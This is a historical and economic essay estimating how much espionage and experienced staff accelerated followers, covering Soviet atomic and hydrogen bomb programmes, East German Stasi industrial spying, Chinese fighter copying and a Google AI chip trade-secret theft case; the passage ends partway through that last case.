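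Klaus Fuchs was by most accounts the most valuable spy. A German communist who had fled to Britain, he joined the British project in 1941 and offered his services to Soviet intelligence the same year. In 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for the US Congress, lists him as one of only three British scientists with complete access to that work.

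Klaus Fuchs worked at Los Alamos from August 1944 to June 1946. While there, he told Moscow about implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze the plutonium until it can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and supplied a description of the bomb.

Theodore Hall, at 19 the youngest scientist on the Manhattan Project, volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union in late 1944. He said decades later that he had thought an American monopoly on the bomb dangerous. In December 1944 he delivered an update on the plutonium bomb, probably the first secret to leave Los Alamos. His courier smuggled out more of his papers in a box of tissues in August 1945. Hall's material was less detailed than Fuchs's, but it gave Moscow a second source on the same bomb. This helped because Beria, the secret police chief, distrusted his spies' reports.

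David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, sketched the bomb and the parts he worked on. He couldn't provide a formula that a Soviet official asked him for, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy rated him the least effective of the four men it considered.

The other two had worked on reactors in Canada. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist, had visited the Chicago laboratory that developed the first American reactors, and he gave Soviet intelligence a written report on what he knew. Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist, defected to the Soviet Union in 1950. The committee had no proof that he had spied before then, though OSTI says he had.

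### How Kurchatov used the reports

Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, first saw the stolen papers in late 1942. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, recorded in 2018, Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that when Kurchatov read the MAUD report, he thought that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had believed.

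In 1941 the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235 rather than tons. They started from an openly published paper by Rudolf Peierls, which was also the basis of his similar calculation with Otto Frisch. The German invasion stopped Zeldovich and Khariton's work before they could publish it.

Carnegie Quarterly quotes Kurchatov writing to a senior official that the intelligence allowed his project "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the work. But he couldn't tell most of his scientists that the intelligence existed, so he would propose a promising line of research in a meeting, and they would investigate it themselves. Many assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for wonderful intuition.

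This method let him check the stolen papers and his physicists' work against each other. If his physicists reached the same result as a stolen paper, the paper was probably genuine and their work was probably right. The method also limited the time saved, because the scientists still had to do the calculations and experiments. The papers mainly spared them from trying approaches that would have failed.

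The intelligence could also help Kurchatov choose between production methods. The United States had built three plants for uranium-235, each using a different process, and gaseous diffusion turned out to be far better than the others. Because Fuchs had worked on this process, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy argued that the Soviet Union could avoid many "costly false leads". The saving may have been smaller than this suggests, because Holloway says that the Soviet Union, like the United States, was in such a hurry that it pursued every path. A state that has the resources to pursue several routes at once may prefer to do so rather than trust a spy's advice on which to drop.

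Copying the bomb was more straightforward. Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov were under pressure to build a bomb quickly, so they used the American plutonium design they had information about. Holloway thinks the Soviet bomb was probably not an exact copy, because reproducing every detail would have been more expensive.

### The estimates

| Who made the estimate | Time saved | What it covers |
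|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1951 | At least 18 months | Fuchs, Pontecorvo, May and Greenglass |
| Former head of an East German nuclear institute | Two years | Fuchs alone |
| Russian physicists, speaking to Peierls | One to two years | Fuchs alone |
| Holloway's book, as Carnegie Quarterly summarises it | Soviet bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence | All intelligence about the American bomb |
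| OSTI | At least 12 to 18 months | All Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project |

OSTI cites Holloway's book as one of its two authorities, so the agreement between these two estimates is not independent confirmation. They also don't match perfectly, because Holloway's dates run from the beginning of 1951 (16 months after the Soviet test) to the end of 1952 (40 months after it), which allows for a saving of more than three years.

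The Joint Committee at least explained how it got its number. It judged that if the United States had known early in the Second World War what the Soviet Union learned by the end of 1945, the American project would have been at least 18 months further ahead by 1951. The same knowledge might have saved the Soviet Union much less time, because it was also short of uranium. It had hardly any in 1945, whereas the Americans had a supply from the Belgian Congo.

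The committee also assumed the worst about two of the four spies it counted. It thought it prudent to suppose that May had told Moscow nearly everything important he knew, and it included Pontecorvo without knowing whether he had passed on anything before 1950. But it didn't list Hall among the proven spies. Its estimate covered the whole Soviet atomic programme up to 1951, with no separate figure for the date of the first test.

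Some estimates were larger. William Laurence, a science writer for The New York Times, reported that Fuchs's former associates at Los Alamos estimated the saving at a year or more. Laurence himself was convinced it was at least three years and possibly ten, but he gave no calculation in the passage the committee reprinted.

Max Perutz, a scientist who had been interned with Fuchs in 1940, doubted that anyone could make such an estimate. Writing in the London Review of Books in 1987, he reported the East German and Russian figures but noted that research doesn't progress in a straight line from a problem to its solution. The Germans never achieved a sustained chain reaction, which he attributed to one wrong measurement. He thought the Soviet Union might have taken many more years without Fuchs. Perutz's objection is a good one, but a lucky idea could also have brought Soviet scientists to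 the answer sooner than expected.

### The bomb was waiting for uranium

Bomb designs obtained through espionage could not make up for the Soviet shortage of uranium, which reactors need in large quantities to make plutonium. In May 1945 Kurchatov's laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide, according to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000). The first Soviet experimental reactor took 46 tons of uranium, and the first reactor built to produce plutonium, in 1948, took another 150.

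The quickest way to get uranium was to take it from defeated Germany. Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went there in May 1945 and learned that a company had sent a large stock to a town called Neustadt. Germany had about 20 towns of that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone. In the tenth they visited, the two men found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide at a leather tannery. Another Soviet group found nearly 100 tons at a bombed factory north of Berlin. Kurchatov wrote in 1946 that the search had brought back a total of 300 tons of uranium compounds.

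Khariton later said that Kurchatov thought the German uranium had saved a year. Oleynikov takes this to mean a year for the whole project, while in Holloway's version it was a year on the first experimental reactor. Finishing that reactor a year earlier would bring the bomb forward by a year only if all the later work could not proceed without it. Oleynikov's reading is plausible because the production reactor depended on the same scarce uranium. He thinks the uranium may have been the most important factor that accelerated the Soviet project, or even made it possible.

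The Americans had tried to keep the Soviet Union from getting German uranium. Their troops removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was about to come under Soviet control, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had a German uranium plant bombed. But in 1946 the Soviet Union found large deposits in its zone of Germany. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet project, and about half of them were mining or looking for uranium.

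Production problems continued even after the uranium arrived. Kurchatov had promised a bomb in 1947 but missed that date because of trouble with uranium enrichment and plutonium production, including a long shutdown of the first reactor. These delays are the main reason to doubt that a stolen design could have saved one or two years.

### Why the savings don't add up

The German uranium and the stolen design affected each other's value, which a simple calculation shows. Stalin ordered the crash programme in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its bomb 48 months later. Suppose that without the German uranium the plutonium would have been ready at month 60, a year later. Suppose also that Soviet physicists would have needed 54 months to design a bomb on their own, whereas the stolen design was always ready before the plutonium. (The 54 months is an invented number.) The bomb is finished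 when both the plutonium and the design are ready:

| | Stolen design | Soviet scientists design it alone |
|---|---|---|
| With German uranium | Month 48 | Month 54 |
| Without German uranium | Month 60 | Month 60 |

Together, the German uranium and the stolen design bring the bomb forward by 12 months, from month 60 to month 48. The uranium alone saves six months. The design alone saves nothing, because the bomb would still have to wait for its plutonium, but with the uranium it saves another six months. The uranium therefore saves 12 months if Moscow has the stolen design, and adding the design's six months to that figure would count them twice.

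The estimate of time saved depends on the invented figure for how long Soviet physicists would have needed to design a bomb themselves. If they could have done it within 48 months, the stolen design would have saved no time. If they had needed 72 months, it would have saved two years once they had the German uranium.

The American experience suggests that they might have managed it in time. Los Alamos began work in 1943 and tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945. The Soviet weapons laboratory opened in the spring of 1946, more than three years before its first test, so it had longer. But Los Alamos had many of the world's best physicists, and it had plutonium to experiment with.

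The stolen design may have saved some time even though the plutonium was the last part to be ready. Fuchs reported that plutonium has a property that rules out the simplest type of bomb. Holloway says this was completely new to the Soviet scientists because they had no samples to test. They could hardly have discovered it before their first reactor started in December 1946, and perhaps not until well after that. Until then, they might have worked on a bomb that could never have functioned. Fuchs's warning let them develop the right kind of bomb while others were still building the reactors.

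### Did the spies also speed up the plutonium?

A defender of the larger estimates can reply that spies passed on information about how to produce fissile material as well as the design of the bomb. If the production information let Kurchatov choose and build a reactor sooner, it shortened the step that was holding up the bomb.

There is some evidence that espionage saved the Soviet project time. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* describes the first Soviet reactor and the first Soviet bomb as almost exact copies of American ones. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who spied for the Soviets, had learned in Chicago about several problems the Americans overcame in building their plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. OSTI also mentions a physicist, known only by the codename MAR, who began supplying information in 1943 and moved to Hanford that October.

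But historians know much less about the information these men handed over than about Fuchs's. Pontecorvo's speciality was the Canadian reactor, which used heavy water to slow down neutrons, while Kurchatov's first reactor used graphite. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy said that Fuchs's knowledge of production was mainly about uranium-235, and that without another informant the Soviet Union would have had a broad gap in its understanding of reactors. Espionage may therefore have saved the most valuable time on reactors, where its contribution is hardest to document.

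The evidence that espionage saved time is weaker for the separation plants. Fuchs gave Moscow 13 papers and a report of at least 35 pages on gaseous diffusion, yet the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Building the plants took far more than theory, and the project relied on captured and recruited German scientists for part of the work. Holloway says the first Soviet bomb would have been a simpler uranium one if the plants had been ready earlier. Since they weren't, the diffusion papers can have done little to bring forward the 1949 test, whatever help they gave later.

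A saving of about a year is a reasonable estimate, but the evidence doesn't rule out a few months or three years. Espionage would have saved no time only if the reports were useless to the people building the reactors and Soviet physicists would have solved implosion on their own before the plutonium arrived. Each is possible, but Kurchatov, who knew the reports better than anyone, thought they had spared his project a great deal of work.

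### Why the American forecast is a bad yardstick

In July 1948, CIA analysts gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

The four years between the forecast date of 1953 and the first Soviet test in 1949 are not a reliable measure of the time espionage saved, because the forecast was wrong for several other reasons. The analysts overlooked the proof of feasibility and, as Steury points out, made no allowance for what Moscow gained from information published after the war or from German scientists.

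The analysts' largest mistake was to underestimate the Soviet uranium supply. They believed that the Soviet Union had so little good ore that neither German experts nor stolen secrets could help it much. Sceptics of espionage use the same reasoning today when they argue that secrets save little time unless they speed up the slowest step. The logic was sound, but the estimate of the ore came from prewar geological surveys, which missed deposits that the Soviet Union was already mining in the Urals.

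The CIA even had evidence that the estimate was too low. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The entire United States produced three to five tons a year, and the only use for so much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal. Each month's shipment was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium. But the analysts concluded that the Soviet Union couldn't have enough ore for such a large programme, and kept their forecast.

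The supposed saving also depends on which forecast one picks. A CIA report of June 1947 gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb, which would mean the spies saved four months. British intelligence expected a bomb by January 1951, which would make the saving 16 months. Kurchatov's own first target was 1947, and by that standard the bomb was about two years late, even with the spies' help.

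## Did the American hydrogen bomb speed up the Soviet one?

The American hydrogen bomb test probably did speed up the Soviet hydrogen bomb. The best-known reconstruction implies a gain of one to three years, but it depends heavily on one physicist's judgement. Officials in Washington had argued in secret about whether to build the hydrogen bomb after the Soviet atomic test of August 1949. It would be much more powerful than an atomic bomb, getting much of its energy from fusing light nuclei. Before anyone had tested one, opponents already worried about what an American success would show the rest of the world.

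### Two kinds of hydrogen bomb

President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950. On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded a device called Mike on a Pacific atoll. It released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons), roughly a thousand times as much as the first atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, and one with a yield of a few megatons in November 1955.

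The two Soviet bombs were quite different. Herbert York explains in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the 1953 bomb used a relatively large amount of fissile material to ignite a fairly small amount of fusion fuel. It yielded about 0.4 megatons, less than the largest American pure fission bomb, and its designers couldn't have scaled it up to several megatons.

Mike worked in two stages, and as far as outsiders can tell, the Soviet bomb of 1955 did too. A fission bomb goes off first, and its energy compresses and ignites a separate supply of fusion fuel, so a small fission explosion can set off an almost unlimited fusion explosion. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had invented this design at Los Alamos in early 1951. York uses the word "superbomb" only for weapons of this kind. The dispute is about how Soviet scientists arrived at the same idea.

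### The warning of 1949

In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. In a memorandum published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Commission described a bomb that would obliterate 100 or more square miles. The advisers met for two days under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, and all eight who attended opposed the effort.

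The majority of the General Advisory Committee (1949) objected to developing the hydrogen bomb largely on moral grounds, since a weapon with no upper limit on its explosive power might become "a weapon of genocide". But they also wrote that mankind would be better off without "a demonstration of the feasibility of such a weapon" until world opinion had changed.

Nobody yet knew whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. The committee thought an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. It also thought that no experiment short of a full test would add much to confidence in a design. So the United States could only find out by exploding one. The Americans had kept Fermi's reactor secret, but they couldn't hide an explosion that size, so Moscow would also learn that the bomb was feasible.

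Supporters of the bomb replied that the Soviet Union would get one sooner or later, and that holding back would at best make the United States a second-class power. The committee's majority thought it "by no means certain" that the Russians would produce one within a decade. They added that an American hydrogen bomb wouldn't deter the Russians from trying, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. The point about retaliation would hold even if nothing the United States did affected when the Soviet Union got a hydrogen bomb.

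In a separate opinion, Fermi and I. I. Rabi proposed that the United States invite other countries to pledge not to build the weapon. They thought American instruments would very probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

Truman rejected the committee's advice. But an essay in The New York Review of Books points out that bringing the world into the thermonuclear age took two national decisions, and Washington controlled only one. York reports that both countries had studied the subject for years and began high-priority programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950. Truman's order therefore can't have started Soviet interest in the weapon. If the Americans sped up the Soviet bomb, they probably did it later, by testing.

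### The proposal to postpone Mike

The argument started again in 1952, once Los Alamos had a design that looked likely to work. The State Department's Panel of Consultants on Disarmament included Oppenheimer, Allen Dulles of the CIA and Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war. According to the department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Bush suggested on 6 May that the United States offer not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. The agreement would need no inspectors, because each side would notice if the other broke it.

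The panel agreed that month to propose delaying Mike, and Bush took the idea to the Secretary of State, Dean Acheson. In *The H-Bomb*, Hirsch and Mathews (1990) quote the reasons Bush and Oppenheimer later gave. Bush believed that the test "would be of advantage to Russia in the prosecution of their program". Oppenheimer said the panel had expected the Soviets to "get a lot of information out of it". Both were testifying at Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954, after Mike but before the Soviet Union had a superbomb. Oppenheimer's accusers at the hearing treated his opposition to the test as a sign of disloyalty.

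Bush had good reason to think that debris from a test could be informative. He had headed the panel that reviewed the evidence from the first Soviet atomic test, and the panel had learned much about the bomb's type and how the Soviets had made it.

Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, also wanted a delay, in his case because he thought it wrong to hold the test three days before a presidential election. The government went ahead on schedule, and Mike destroyed the island it stood on.

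### What York thought would have happened

York had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory. In his article, whose argument he developed in the book *The Advisors* (1976), he asks what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice in 1950. He assumes that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and still tested its first fusion device in August 1953. The United States would meanwhile have kept improving its fission bombs, including by "boosting" them with a little fusion fuel, and would already have tested a half-megaton fission bomb.

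In York's scenario, the Soviet test of 1953 then frightens the Americans into a crash programme of their own. If that programme had taken as long as the real one, Mike would have gone off in April 1956. York thought the work would probably have gone faster, since by 1953 the Americans had much better computers and would have had test results from boosting. He put the date between September 1955 and April 1956.

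York couldn't know when the Soviet superbomb would have followed, so he gave two versions:

| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's "worst plausible" world | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| York's "most probable" world | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

The strict no-difference claim is true in the "worst plausible" world, where the Soviet date doesn't move. Even there, the United States would have been at most about five months behind. York thought such a gap meant little, because turning one successful test into a large stockpile takes a long time, and the Americans had more production capacity.

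In York's "most probable" world, the Soviet bomb comes one to three years later than it did, which is his implied estimate of the acceleration. He argues that without the Mike test, Soviet scientists wouldn't have known of a much better way to build a hydrogen bomb than the one they tested in 1953, and would have had no debris to analyse.

York believed the Soviets needed the hint, so in this world he has them succeed only after a delayed American test has shown them that a better way exists. His dates therefore can't be evidence for that belief. His evidence is a general comparison of how weapons technology had advanced in the two countries, which made him doubt that Soviet scientists would take such a large and novel step so soon on their own.

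Bethe had given a more specific reason in a secret history of the American programme, written in May 1952. The Teller-Ulam design, he said, "came about by a series of accidents". One was that the device chosen over two others for a 1951 test happened to introduce the mechanism that Teller later adapted. Bethe thought it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Russians had followed a similar course. This supports York, though it doesn't rule out the Russians having reached the idea by a more direct route.

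### Fuchs had passed on a design that didn't work

Many Americans believed that Fuchs had already given the hydrogen bomb to the Soviets. In April 1946 he attended a secret conference at Los Alamos on the "Super", the design of the time. The Super consisted of a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. An atomic bomb would heat part of the deuterium until it began to fuse, and the reaction was supposed to spread through the rest.

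In 1950, calculations by Ulam and others showed that neither step would work. Starting the reaction would take very large amounts of tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen. A reactor that makes one kilogram of tritium could instead make about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Even if the reaction started, the deuterium would lose heat faster than fusion could replace it.

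Bethe concluded that every important point of the 1946 programme was wrong. He wrote that if the Soviets had relied on Fuchs, "we can only be happy", because they would have wasted a lot of effort. The Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009) reports that most scholars judge Fuchs's tips too early, too sketchy and too inaccurate to have helped much.

Fuchs may have sped up the American bomb more than the Soviet one. Hirsch and Mathews write that the revelations about his spying definitely influenced Truman's second order, six weeks after the first, for an all-out programme. The United States was hurrying partly because it feared that the Soviet Union had a secret that turned out to be worthless.

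### Was the secret in the fallout?

Hirsch and Mathews argue that the Americans gave away the real secret themselves by exploding Mike. Fusion in strongly compressed fuel produces a very dense burst of neutrons. Heavy nuclei absorb many of them and turn into unusual isotopes, which drift around the world. Scientists discovered two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in Mike's debris. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that a competent group could have worked out from such debris that the fuel had been compressed, which he called the "key to the whole business".

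Bethe recalled that British scientists told him in 1960 that they had got the idea for their hydrogen bomb from debris of the 1955 Soviet test, which the United States had given them. If he remembered correctly, a follower can learn the principle from fallout, but the British case doesn't show that the Soviets did so in 1952. Bethe had no explanation for how China got a hydrogen bomb so quickly, and sooner than France, which had been well ahead in fission bombs.

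Bethe agreed that three years was about the time the Soviets would have needed to study the fallout and build a bomb. The timing is weak evidence that the fallout helped them, since Soviet scientists who had the idea independently in 1953 or 1954 might also have been ready by November 1955. And nine months after Mike, the Soviet Union was still testing the older kind of device. Its scientists may have been too far along to change it, but the test gives no sign that they had already learned the secret.

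Other specialists doubted that the debris would have been enough. De Geer (1991), in *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb*, argued that signs of a dense burst of neutrons wouldn't by themselves lead an analyst to the Teller-Ulam idea, and that he would need another clue. Carson Mark, who succeeded Bethe at Los Alamos, doubted that the Soviets could have deduced the secret from Mike's debris, according to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*. Teller and others thought Andrei Sakharov, the leading physicist on the Soviet bomb, was clever enough to have invented it unaided. (Teller had pressed for the earliest possible test, so he had a reason to prefer this explanation.)

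Soviet participants later said that they had botched collecting the fallout from the Mike test, learned nothing useful from it and came up with the idea on their own. National pride gave them a motive to say so, and York pointed out that Kurchatov took a special interest in the fallout from American tests. But nobody has produced a Soviet analysis that contradicts them, and Hirsch and Mathews concede that they don't know whether the Soviets used the fallout.

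The Americans produced more debris in March 1954, 20 months before the Soviet superbomb, when they exploded Bravo, a 15-megaton device that used the same principle as Mike. The Harvard Gazette (2009) reports that the historian Mark Kramer suspects the Soviets did the work themselves with help from an analysis of Bravo's fallout. At the same discussion, Holloway agreed that knowing the Americans had the answer may have been enough of a stimulus.

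Holloway's point matters most for York's case, because Soviet scientists could learn that someone had made a 10-megaton explosion without collecting any debris. If they did botch the collection, only one of York's two reasons for expecting a delay still holds.

### What Sakharov's testimony answers

Sakharov wrote in his 1990 memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and Beria from developing the hydrogen bomb, because they already understood its potential and would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov was a physicist and didn't take part in the leadership's decisions, but his account fits the fact that the two programmes started at about the same time.

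Sakharov's judgement of Stalin counts strongly against the committee's hope that the United States could set an example. It also makes it doubtful that Stalin would have accepted the test ban Bush proposed in 1952, or kept to it. In York's slightly different best case, the superbomb would have come so late that Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin, might have agreed to do without it. York gave this much less than an even chance, and Sakharov's view of Stalin doesn't show what Khrushchev would have done.

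Sakharov's testimony doesn't change York's estimate of the delay, because York had already assumed that the Soviet Union would keep working on a hydrogen bomb whatever the United States did. Stalin could order his physicists to continue, but he couldn't control when they would think of the two-stage design.

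## How far do stolen secrets and departing staff carry other followers?

Stolen secrets usually close only part of a follower's gap with the leader, and they seem to help most when that gap is already small. The best evidence comes from East Germany, whose spies collected Western companies' secrets for two decades. Experienced staff who join a rival can bring skill as well as secrets, but the rival still needs factories. In AI, the courts have established at least one large theft, but nobody has shown how much time it saved anyone.

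### Two decades of East German spying

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, kept a database of the technical information its informants sent from the West. Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to estimate how much the spying helped East German industry. Their working paper of the same name (2017) explains the method in detail.

The database lists 189,725 pieces of information, each with a date, a source and keywords such as "Microelectronics" or "IBM". The two economists used the keywords to match 151,627 of these pieces to 16 industrial sectors. They also calculated the gap between West and East German total factor productivity in each sector, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

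They then tested whether the gap narrowed more in sectors that had recently received more information. They compared the information that arrived over three years, relative to the sector's output, with the change in the gap over the next three. They allowed for lasting differences between sectors, for events that affected every sector in the same year, for patent applications and for the size of the gap at the start. Leaving those out, their main result is:

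change in the log productivity gap = −0.049 × (pieces of information per million euros of output)

A well-supplied sector typically received 1.4 more pieces of information per million euros than an average one (one standard deviation). That extra information narrowed the gap by about 7% (0.049 × 1.4).

Glitz and Meyersson tested whether the Stasi had spied hardest in industries that were going to catch up anyway. They used only the variation in spying that came from informants already in place in 1970, whom the Stasi couldn't have chosen with later trends in mind, and the estimated effect was somewhat larger. They also checked 18 other developed countries that didn't receive the stolen information, and found no clear link between the spying and those countries' productivity relative to West Germany's.

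Without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower by the end of the Cold War, according to the 2020 article. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes this as productivity about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been, and puts the returns at roughly 10 billion euros a year. But the article's 2017 version, based on the same database, implied a difference of only about 6%. The direction of the effect looks fairly solid, but its size evidently depends a lot on the method of calculation.

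East German productivity grew by about 1.5% a year on average, so the spying was worth, very crudely, about four years of growth on the earlier estimate and nine on the later one. The conversion is crude because some of that growth came from the spying itself, and because a rise in productivity is not the same as mastering a technology sooner. The spying also took 20 years and almost 3,000 informants.

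Most of what they sent was probably dispensable. The Stasi graded many of the reports, and only 2.8% of the graded ones were "very valuable", yet these had by far the largest effect. (Oddly, reports with low grades also seemed to help more than average ones, so either the graders or the statistics were not entirely reliable.)

### Did spying replace East Germany's own research?

Stolen information replaced East Germany's own research to some extent. Sectors that received more of it later applied for fewer patents. The 2017 estimates imply that one standard deviation more information led to about 0.16 fewer applications per million euros of output, compared with an average of 0.31. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, though, because an engineer who has copied a West German process can't easily patent it.

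The historian Kristie Macrakis, who worked from the Stasi's files, concluded that the programme ultimately failed. She argued that the secrecy demanded by high-tech espionage conflicted with the openness good research needs, and that East Germany's own innovation suffered as it put more money into stealing. Glitz and Meyersson agree that the programme harmed research but still call it a success, since productivity rose even after they allowed for the lost patents. Their data end in 1989, so they can't settle whether neglecting its own research for 20 years would have harmed the country later.

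Macrakis's strongest evidence comes from electronics, the Stasi's main target, which accounted for about 100,000 of the 151,627 items. In November 1986 the head of the optics and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered manufacturing information in May 1988, a sample in June and the chip technology in September, nearly two years after the request. The Stasi recorded the order as only partly fulfilled.

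East Germany stole more in electronics than in any other sector, but still fell further behind West Germany. West German electronics was 376% more productive than East German electronics in 1972 and 416% more productive in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without spying the gap would have been 562% in 1989.

### Why the plans for a fighter may not be enough

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, are much more sceptical about copying. They compare two attempts to match a leader's best weapon. Before the First World War, Germany overcame unfavourable conditions to quickly build an equivalent of the Dreadnought, the British battleship that had made older ones obsolete. China has struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter despite global trade in components and an enormous cyber-espionage campaign.

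They attribute the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-22 on 1.7 million. Each part can interfere with many others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. An error of a tenth of a millimetre can matter in a modern jet engine.

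According to Gilli and Gilli, an imitator has an advantage only if it can easily build up the industry it needs to use foreign designs, and if the leader's know-how spreads easily. Both were true for an industrial country in 1900, when the main problem was raising enough capital. By the time of the F-22, the follower needed an advanced aerospace industry before the stolen files were much use. Much of the remaining know-how wasn't in the files because it belonged to teams of engineers who had learned it by building earlier aircraft.

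Two cases are weak evidence for a general law about technology, and a battleship and a stealth fighter differ in many ways besides complexity. The political scientist Robert Farley questioned the comparison, and the two scholars replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). Their Chinese case also ends in 2018. The basic point about entry barriers is still convincing, and East German electronics fits it well.

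### How both studies can be right

Gilli and Gilli look at how far a follower remains behind the leader, while Glitz and Meyersson estimate something closer to how much espionage speeds the follower up. China could have gained ten years from espionage and still trail the United States in fighters, so its failure to match the F-22 doesn't show that copying saves no time.

Both studies also suggest that followers already close to the leader benefit most. Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four groups by the size of the initial gap between East Germany and the West. A given amount of information had about 12 times as large an effect in the group with the smallest gap as in the group with the largest, where they couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. This fits Gilli and Gilli's argument that a country now needs a very advanced weapons industry before it can copy foreign designs,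 since a country with such an industry is unlikely to be far behind.

How much a follower gains also depends on the type of technology. East Germany already had chemical plants and textile mills, so it could use a better process for making polyester in an existing factory. A stealth fighter needs materials, engines and software that all work together, and a follower that lacks one of them may gain little from complete plans for the others.

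Stolen secrets most help a follower that was already close to succeeding on its own. They may save it only a short time, but that may be enough to remove the leader's advantage.

Theft can also close a gap by slowing the leader. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2026) studied 164 publicly known incidents of espionage against American firms. China benefited from 80% of them. The victims' revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40% within five years. Firms that spies targeted unsuccessfully had no such decline, which is good evidence that the theft caused the damage.

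Kao and Tadepalli found no sign that Chinese exporters gained market share in the affected industries. China may still have gained, because companies may have used the secrets at home, and Chinese exports were rising even in industries where the spying had failed. The victims' losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a secret stays valuable for longer. AI is among the most research-intensive industries, so a stolen method may be out of date before the thief gets it working.

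### People who have done it before

Britain, another follower, built its atomic bomb with experienced people rather than stolen plans. British scientists, including William Penney, had worked at Los Alamos during the war. In August 1946 the United States passed a law that ended nuclear cooperation even with its allies. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. Penney led the design work, and Britain tested a plutonium bomb in October 1952.

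The American law could stop new information from reaching Britain, but Penney and his colleagues still remembered how they had built the last bomb. Even so, Britain needed seven years from Hiroshima to get its own bomb, while the Soviet Union, with its spies' reports, needed four. Britain also started later and had far less money to spend, so the difference doesn't show that stolen papers are worth more than experienced people. Its first large reactor for making plutonium began running only in October 1950, and neither skilled designers nor a stolen design saves much time while a country is waiting for plutonium.

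In industry, departing staff often take documents with them. Kao and Tadepalli describe a technical director at the American paint company Valspar who had accepted a vice-president's job with a Japanese competitor, Nippon Paint, and downloaded trade secrets to take with him. The authorities arrested him before he could deliver them. Insiders can also help a rival with commercial rather than technical information. From 2003 to 2009 a manager ran operations at a Chinese plant owned by Orbit Irrigation, an American sprinkler maker. She passed Orbit's pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor, which used it to undercut the company.

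In AI, people who move between companies usually do so legally. Anthropic's founders included several people who had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI. They started the company in 2021 and had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022. Plenty of money from investors and a published paper on GPT-3 also helped, but a new company whose staff had never trained a large model would probably have needed longer.

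### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-documented AI theft concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. From May 2022 to May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that lets thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

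While still at Google, Ding became involved with one Chinese company, Rongshu, and founded another, Zhisuan. In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan cited experience with Google's ten-thousand-card computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

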